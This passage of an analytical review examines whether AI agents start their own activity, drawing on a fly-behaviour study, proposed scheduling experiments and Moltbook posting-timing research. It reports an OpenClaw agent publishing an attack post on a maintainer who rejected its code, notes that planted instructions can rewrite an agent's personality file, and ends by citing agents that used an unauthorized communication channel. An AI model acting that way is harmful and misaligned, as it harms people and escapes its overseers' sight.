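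Scores like these measure how well a system responds to someone else's needs. Annotators decide when the agent should act, so an agent would get a perfect score by acting whenever the user's situation called for it and at no other time. A smoke alarm could get a perfect score on a benchmark of fires. An agent that often started its own projects would score badly. A low score is also hard to interpret, because an assistant that constantly interrupts may have poor judgement about the user without having any purpose of its own.

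The tests still help identify which part of a system determines when it acts. In Liu and colleagues' system, the small network determines when to speak and the language model determines what to suggest. As with the heartbeat timer, whether speech is triggered from inside the system depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Either way, the part that triggers it does not change during use.

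### Fruit flies in a white drum

Biologists face a similar problem when an animal's behaviour looks spontaneous, because they may have missed a stimulus. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) tried to rule this out by gluing fruit flies to small hooks and measuring their attempts to turn. Thirteen flies flew for 30 minutes inside a plain white drum, where trying to turn had no effect on what they saw. Two other groups of 13 could rotate their surroundings by trying to turn. One group's drum had a single stripe, and the other's had an even pattern.

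The flies in the white drum still made sharp turns. Maye and colleagues studied the intervals between turns to test whether the turns were simply the result of noise in the brain. If noise caused turns at a steady average rate, a turn would be equally likely at every moment, no matter how long ago the last one was. The flies' intervals didn't fit this pattern, called a Poisson process. A process whose rate also varied at random fit better. But shuffling the flies' intervals destroyed part of their pattern, so their order mattered in a way that random variation in the rate couldn't explain. The researchers concluded that the fly's brain contains an "initiator" that generates turns, and doesn't just convert input into output with some noise added.

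This is good evidence that the timing came from inside the fly, but it doesn't show what the turns were for. Maye and colleagues suggest that the turns may be a way of searching, but the experiment didn't test this. One sign of the initiator was that nonlinear forecasting methods predicted the flies' turning better than linear ones. This sign isn't unique to animals, because a simple computer simulation with three connected generators also showed it under unstable settings, although its turns then no longer looked like a fly's. The researchers analysed only flights that lasted the full 30 minutes without a break, so we can't tell from their data how often a fly would stop.

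A fair parallel for a model would keep everything constant except what the model itself produces. There could be no messages and no changing files, and the prompt couldn't even include the time. A model computes nothing between calls, so the scaffold would have to call it at regular intervals and let it either act or do nothing. Suppose each call has the same prompt and settings and the model has no memory of earlier calls. It then acts with the same probability q every time, and the probability that the next action comes k calls after the last one is

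P(k) = (1 − q)^(k−1) × q

This is the discrete-time version of a Poisson process, the explanation that Maye and colleagues rejected for flies. A model without memory would therefore fail this test of spontaneity, however interesting its actions were.

If the model can keep notes, one call can differ from the next and the timing may develop a pattern. Researchers could shuffle the intervals, as they did with the flies. They could also restore an earlier copy of the notes and see whether the same tendencies return, which nobody can do with a fly's brain. A pattern that depended on the notes would show that the agent's own state affects when it acts. This would be true even if the model had learned its timing from human writing, just as evolution presumably shaped the fly's.

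### A better test

A better experiment would vary the restarts, the instruction and the memory separately.

| Change to the experiment | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| The run ends unless the model asks for another call | Whether the model or the scaffold keeps the activity going |
| The model can set its next wake-up or set none | Whether the timing depends on the model or on a fixed timer |
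| The prompt asks for activity, doesn't mention it, or allows the model to do nothing | How much of the activity is a response to the instruction |
| Researchers erase the notes, restore them or swap them between agents | How much the agent's own history matters |
| The model can open and close channels, such as messages or alerts about changed files | Whether it changes the terms of the interaction as well as the subject |

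In Kozachek and Srivastava's experiment, a model had to act in order to stop, and most runs continued. Researchers could test the effect of continuing by default by comparing this with a version in which the model has to act in order to continue. If the same model continues in the first version and stops in the second, the scaffold's default explains the difference.

Much of the software for such a test already exists, since some coding agents can schedule their own wake-ups. But *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces the description of one such scheduling tool, and it includes advice to the model on how long to sleep. Researchers would have to remove or vary that advice, along with any list of options in a heartbeat prompt. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), which examines the code of companion agents, describes one whose prompt offers exploration, creation,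 contacting someone or rest. Even if that agent chooses rest, it is choosing from options that someone else selected.

None of the experiments above combines all these changes. If an agent kept requesting calls after a neutral prompt, and swapping its notes changed how it opened or closed channels, that would be strong evidence that it meets the weaker version of interactional asymmetry, at least if the notes count as part of the system. An agent that stopped immediately would be harder to interpret, since the 2009 condition doesn't require constant activity.

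## What deployed agents show about who starts and sustains activity

Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. It works much like Reddit, but its rules let only agents post. Within days, accounts there were debating whether they were conscious, announcing a religion about crustaceans and publishing manifestos against humanity, and some observers took this as evidence that the agents were acting by themselves. Researchers could now study agents that thousands of people had set up for their own purposes, in addition to laboratory runs without a task. The forum has also grown far larger than any experiment. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analyses over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents.

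### How an agent comes to post

Many of these agents run on OpenClaw. To join the forum, an agent needs a "skill", a text file of instructions that Moltbook provides. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) quotes the passage that adds an item to the agent's heartbeat checklist. The item has the agent fetch and follow a second file from Moltbook's server if 30 minutes have passed since its last visit. The agent therefore reads the feed about twice an hour and may comment or post. A person also has to verify the agent by email and with a post on X.

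Each visit therefore has several causes outside the model. Someone set the agent up, OpenClaw's developers chose the default heartbeat, and Moltbook writes the list of steps and can change it at any time. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the instructions with 40 days of activity and found six changes. Rate limits and content filters altered the agents' behaviour immediately. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had little effect until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist. Posts per day halved after a redesign of the heartbeat at the start of March.

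Interest in the forum may have been falling anyway, but that wouldn't explain why the same advice worked as a checklist step but not as a suggestion. Moltbook's own staff seem to have set much of the agents' pace, even when nobody was typing prompts.

### Regular and irregular posting

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate agents that were running by themselves from agents that people were prompting. The study covers 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over the forum's first fourteen days. Li reasoned that a heartbeat would produce posts at steady intervals, whereas a person might prompt an agent at any time. The measure of steadiness is

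coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give more than 1. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced. Most accounts had posted fewer than five times, which was too few to classify. Of the other 9,838, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear.

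Li also looked for the first post on each of six viral topics, and none came from a clearly autonomous agent. The first posts about consciousness, the crustacean religion and cryptocurrency came from accounts with irregular timing. The first anti-human post came from an account in the unclear range. Li attributes that topic to people mainly because its share of posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% after a shutdown of the site. For the other two topics, claims about secret languages and the phrase "my human", Li couldn't classify the first account by its timing. The phrase "my human" was in Moltbook's own instructions.

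That leaves four topics whose first account had a timing score. If every classifiable account had been equally likely to start a topic, there would be about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none of the four looked autonomous, so the result is very weak evidence on its own. Li cites more direct evidence that people staged some of the drama. The news site 404 Media found that an exposed database let anyone post as any agent, and Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist.

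### The shutdown

On 31 January, a security breach took Moltbook offline. It reopened on 3 February with every agent's access key reset, so people had to restore access by hand. Li puts the shutdown at 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that the timing measure works, because agents with people actively behind them came back first.

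Two problems weaken this comparison. Li's overall figure for irregular accounts is 54.8%, and Li doesn't explain why the baseline here is 36.9%. The shutdown could also have made steady accounts look irregular. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours for two days before the shutdown and two days after it. A single 44-hour gap in the middle would raise its coefficient to about 1.4, and a 68-hour gap would raise it further. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the gap caused by the shutdown. An author who posted before the shutdown and soon after it would therefore tend to count as human-influenced, even if no human was involved.

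Li also says that heartbeat agents resumed before people did because the agents needed no manual reconfiguration, which is hard to reconcile with a reset of every key. Li uses this to explain why 47.9% of accounts active from 3 to 6 February looked autonomous, up from 9.2% just before the shutdown.

The reset is better evidence about who sustains the interaction. An agent's timer could keep firing throughout, but its calls couldn't reach the forum until someone restored its access, whether the account had posted steadily or erratically. Li reports that of 629 accounts whose steady posting made them look autonomous early on, 474 posted nothing in the later part of the study. Li suspects that people had abandoned them as experiments, though some may never have received a new key.

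This dependence matters most for individuality, because a bacterium that loses contact with its food can swim in search of more, while these agents had to wait for somebody to reconnect them. It doesn't settle who drives the exchange while the connection is open. Telephone customers, for example, decide whom to call even though they can't repair the network.

### Who sets the clock

By "autonomous", Li means roughly that nobody was prompting the agent when it posted. That definition is sensible for finding out who wrote a post, but not for finding out where an agent's activity comes from, because a developer or owner usually sets the heartbeat. An account that posts at regular intervals may be following someone else's schedule more closely than an account that posts irregularly.

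Li also found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the first part of the study, almost all of them on one day. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and Li treats this precision as evidence of a script run by a single person. Mechanical timing is therefore difficult to interpret, because it counts as a sign of human control among these commenters but as a sign of autonomy among the posters.

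Irregular timing is no easier to interpret. Suppose an agent wakes at perfectly regular intervals and posts after each check with the same probability q. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is then

√(1 − q)

If an agent posts after a quarter of its checks, its coefficient is 0.87, which Li would class as unclear. It would have to post after more than three quarters of them to look autonomous. If it were more likely to post when its feed was interesting, its coefficient could exceed 1 without any human involvement.

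| What determines when the account posts | Likely timing | Li's probable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A heartbeat, with a post at every check | Regular | Autonomous |
| A heartbeat, with a post at a quarter of checks | Fairly irregular | Unclear |
| A person's script that posts every hour | Regular | Autonomous |
| A person who prompts the agent now and then | Irregular | Human-influenced |
| An agent that chooses a new delay each time | Irregular | Human-influenced |

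An agent that chooses its own delays is the strongest candidate for being the source of its timing, yet Li's method would probably attribute its posts to a person because they are irregularly timed. Biologists studying fruit flies interpreted irregular behaviour in nearly the opposite way. They found evidence of an internal source in the order of the uneven gaps between the flies' turns.

Ordinary settings can also make an automated agent's activity irregular. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the program postpones a heartbeat while other scheduled work is running, and an owner can restrict heartbeats to certain hours. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports that the 20 most active agents on Moltbook all posted unevenly across the day, some mostly within a few hours. This pattern could reflect when their owners were awake, or a setting that an owner chose once. *Behavioral Transfer in AI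 Agents* (2026) treats round-the-clock activity and regular intervals as signs of automation, so it could miss some automated agents.

Changes to Moltbook's instructions could have a similar effect. Just after Li's study ended, activity surged to 148,897 posts a day, which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute to such a change. An agent that kept following its checklist through a change like this could post at uneven intervals without anyone prompting it. Evidence other than timing can sometimes rule out a human author. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) presents three Moltbook agents with signs of automation that, in Lewis's judgement, rule out a person controlling them. Li acknowledges having no posts known to be human-prompted or autonomous to check the timing method against. The 54.8% is therefore best read as the share of classifiable accounts with irregular timing, not the share that people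 were controlling.

### An agent that managed its own reminders

A case outside Moltbook shows self-scheduling in more detail. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to a widely used Python library. Scott Shambaugh rejected it, and a post of about 1,100 words attacking him then appeared on the agent's blog. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) reproduces an account from the agent's operator, who later came forward anonymously. According to this account, the operator assigned the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, told it to create reminders "for almost everything and to manage those itself", and otherwise sent short messages such as "respond how you want".

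In an earlier post in the same series, Shambaugh described a 59-hour stretch in which the agent worked on GitHub at regular intervals, day and night, with the attack appearing eight hours in. He considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. If the operator's account is true, at least some of that regular timing came from reminders the agent managed. But a default heartbeat would have produced much the same record, so we can't tell from the regular timing who set the schedule. Much of the agent's activity was also a response to other people, and Shambaugh thought its daily pattern probably reflected the hours when American users were active.

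Nobody has published full logs of the agent's internal activity, and the operator had reasons to play down any involvement. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was only pretending to be an agent.

Even on the reading that gives the agent the most autonomy, the operator started the project, gave it a purpose and asked for the reminders. But the operator also told the agent to manage those reminders, which gave it some control over when it next contacted the outside world. This is closer to modulation than a fixed heartbeat is. The account became inactive after Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, so the operator apparently kept the power to end the arrangement.

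### Files that agents can edit

The Rathbun case may also involve an agent rewriting its own personality. Rathbun's personality file, SOUL.md, described the agent as a "scientific programming God", included an instruction not to back down, and ended with a line saying that the file was "yours to evolve". Shambaugh suspects that the file's combative tone came from both the operator and the agent. Some lines contain human-looking spelling mistakes, which suggests the operator wrote them. But the operator couldn't say when two of the most combative lines had appeared, so the agent may have added to the file over time. Without a history of the file, the case doesn't establish that the agent changed its own personality.

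Such an edit could have large effects. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, varying the personality file, the language model or the operating rules.

| What the researchers varied | Shortest average post or comment | Longest average post or comment |
|---|---|---|
| Personality file | 9 words | 261 words |
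| Language model | 96 words | 216 words |
| Operating rules and memory | 66 words | 93 words |

The extremes in the first row came from two agents, one instructed in its file to speak rarely and the other to explain things. Wilson and colleagues had only one agent for each configuration, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between 9 words and 261.

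The experiment doesn't show whether agents would make such changes themselves, because Wilson and colleagues denied all thirteen permission to edit their personality files, citing the drift that Shambaugh had described. They also set up a scheduled job that woke each agent every 20 minutes to work through the same seven steps in order, from checking notifications to updating its memory. Writing a new post was the only step that the checklist left to inspiration. Each agent completed about 400 of the 504 sessions possible in a week, and the researchers sometimes had to restart sessions by hand after server problems or rate limits.

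*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes the typical Moltbook agent as having "delegated agency" because it carries out instructions that people have written into its files. Wilson and colleagues' results fit this description well. 10a Labs adds that the agents' exchanges can still produce outcomes that no single person controls. No single person controls a traffic jam either, so this lack of control doesn't make any one agent the source of the outcome.

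Many deployed agents have more freedom than those in the experiment. Besides editing their own files, OpenClaw agents can install new skills or change their own code, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). But an agent may make an edit because someone else prompted it. OpenClaw's documentation says an agent can update its heartbeat checklist "if you ask it to." It also suggests a standing instruction to replace the checklist when it becomes out of date, which would let the agent decide when to edit it and what to write. Lewis points out that a stranger can also get an agent to rewrite its personality file by planting instructions in something the agent reads. A changed file is therefore weak evidence of self-direction unless a log shows what the agent had read and what instructions it had before the change.

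### Assistants that are always on

OpenClaw spread quickly outside Moltbook. By May 2026, five months after its first code appeared, more than 360,000 people had starred it on GitHub, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. Starring a project is more like bookmarking it than installing it, so this figure doesn't show how many people leave an assistant running or how often it contacts them first.

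The default settings are a reason not to treat every background run as initiative. When an OpenClaw heartbeat fires, the model may read files and do some work, but by default the program doesn't deliver the result to any outside channel. An owner who wants the assistant to write first has to choose a destination, such as the last channel they used. In Nous Research's Hermes, the user sets the heartbeat's prompt and its interval, which can be as short as a minute, and can pause or remove the heartbeat at any time. Such an assistant can send a message that nobody requested that day, but only because its owner made that possible.

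An agent that opened its own communication channel would be better evidence of interactional asymmetry than one that used a channel its owner had switched on. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a report on an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, describes agents in a 2026 evaluation that communicated through a channel nobody had authorized.
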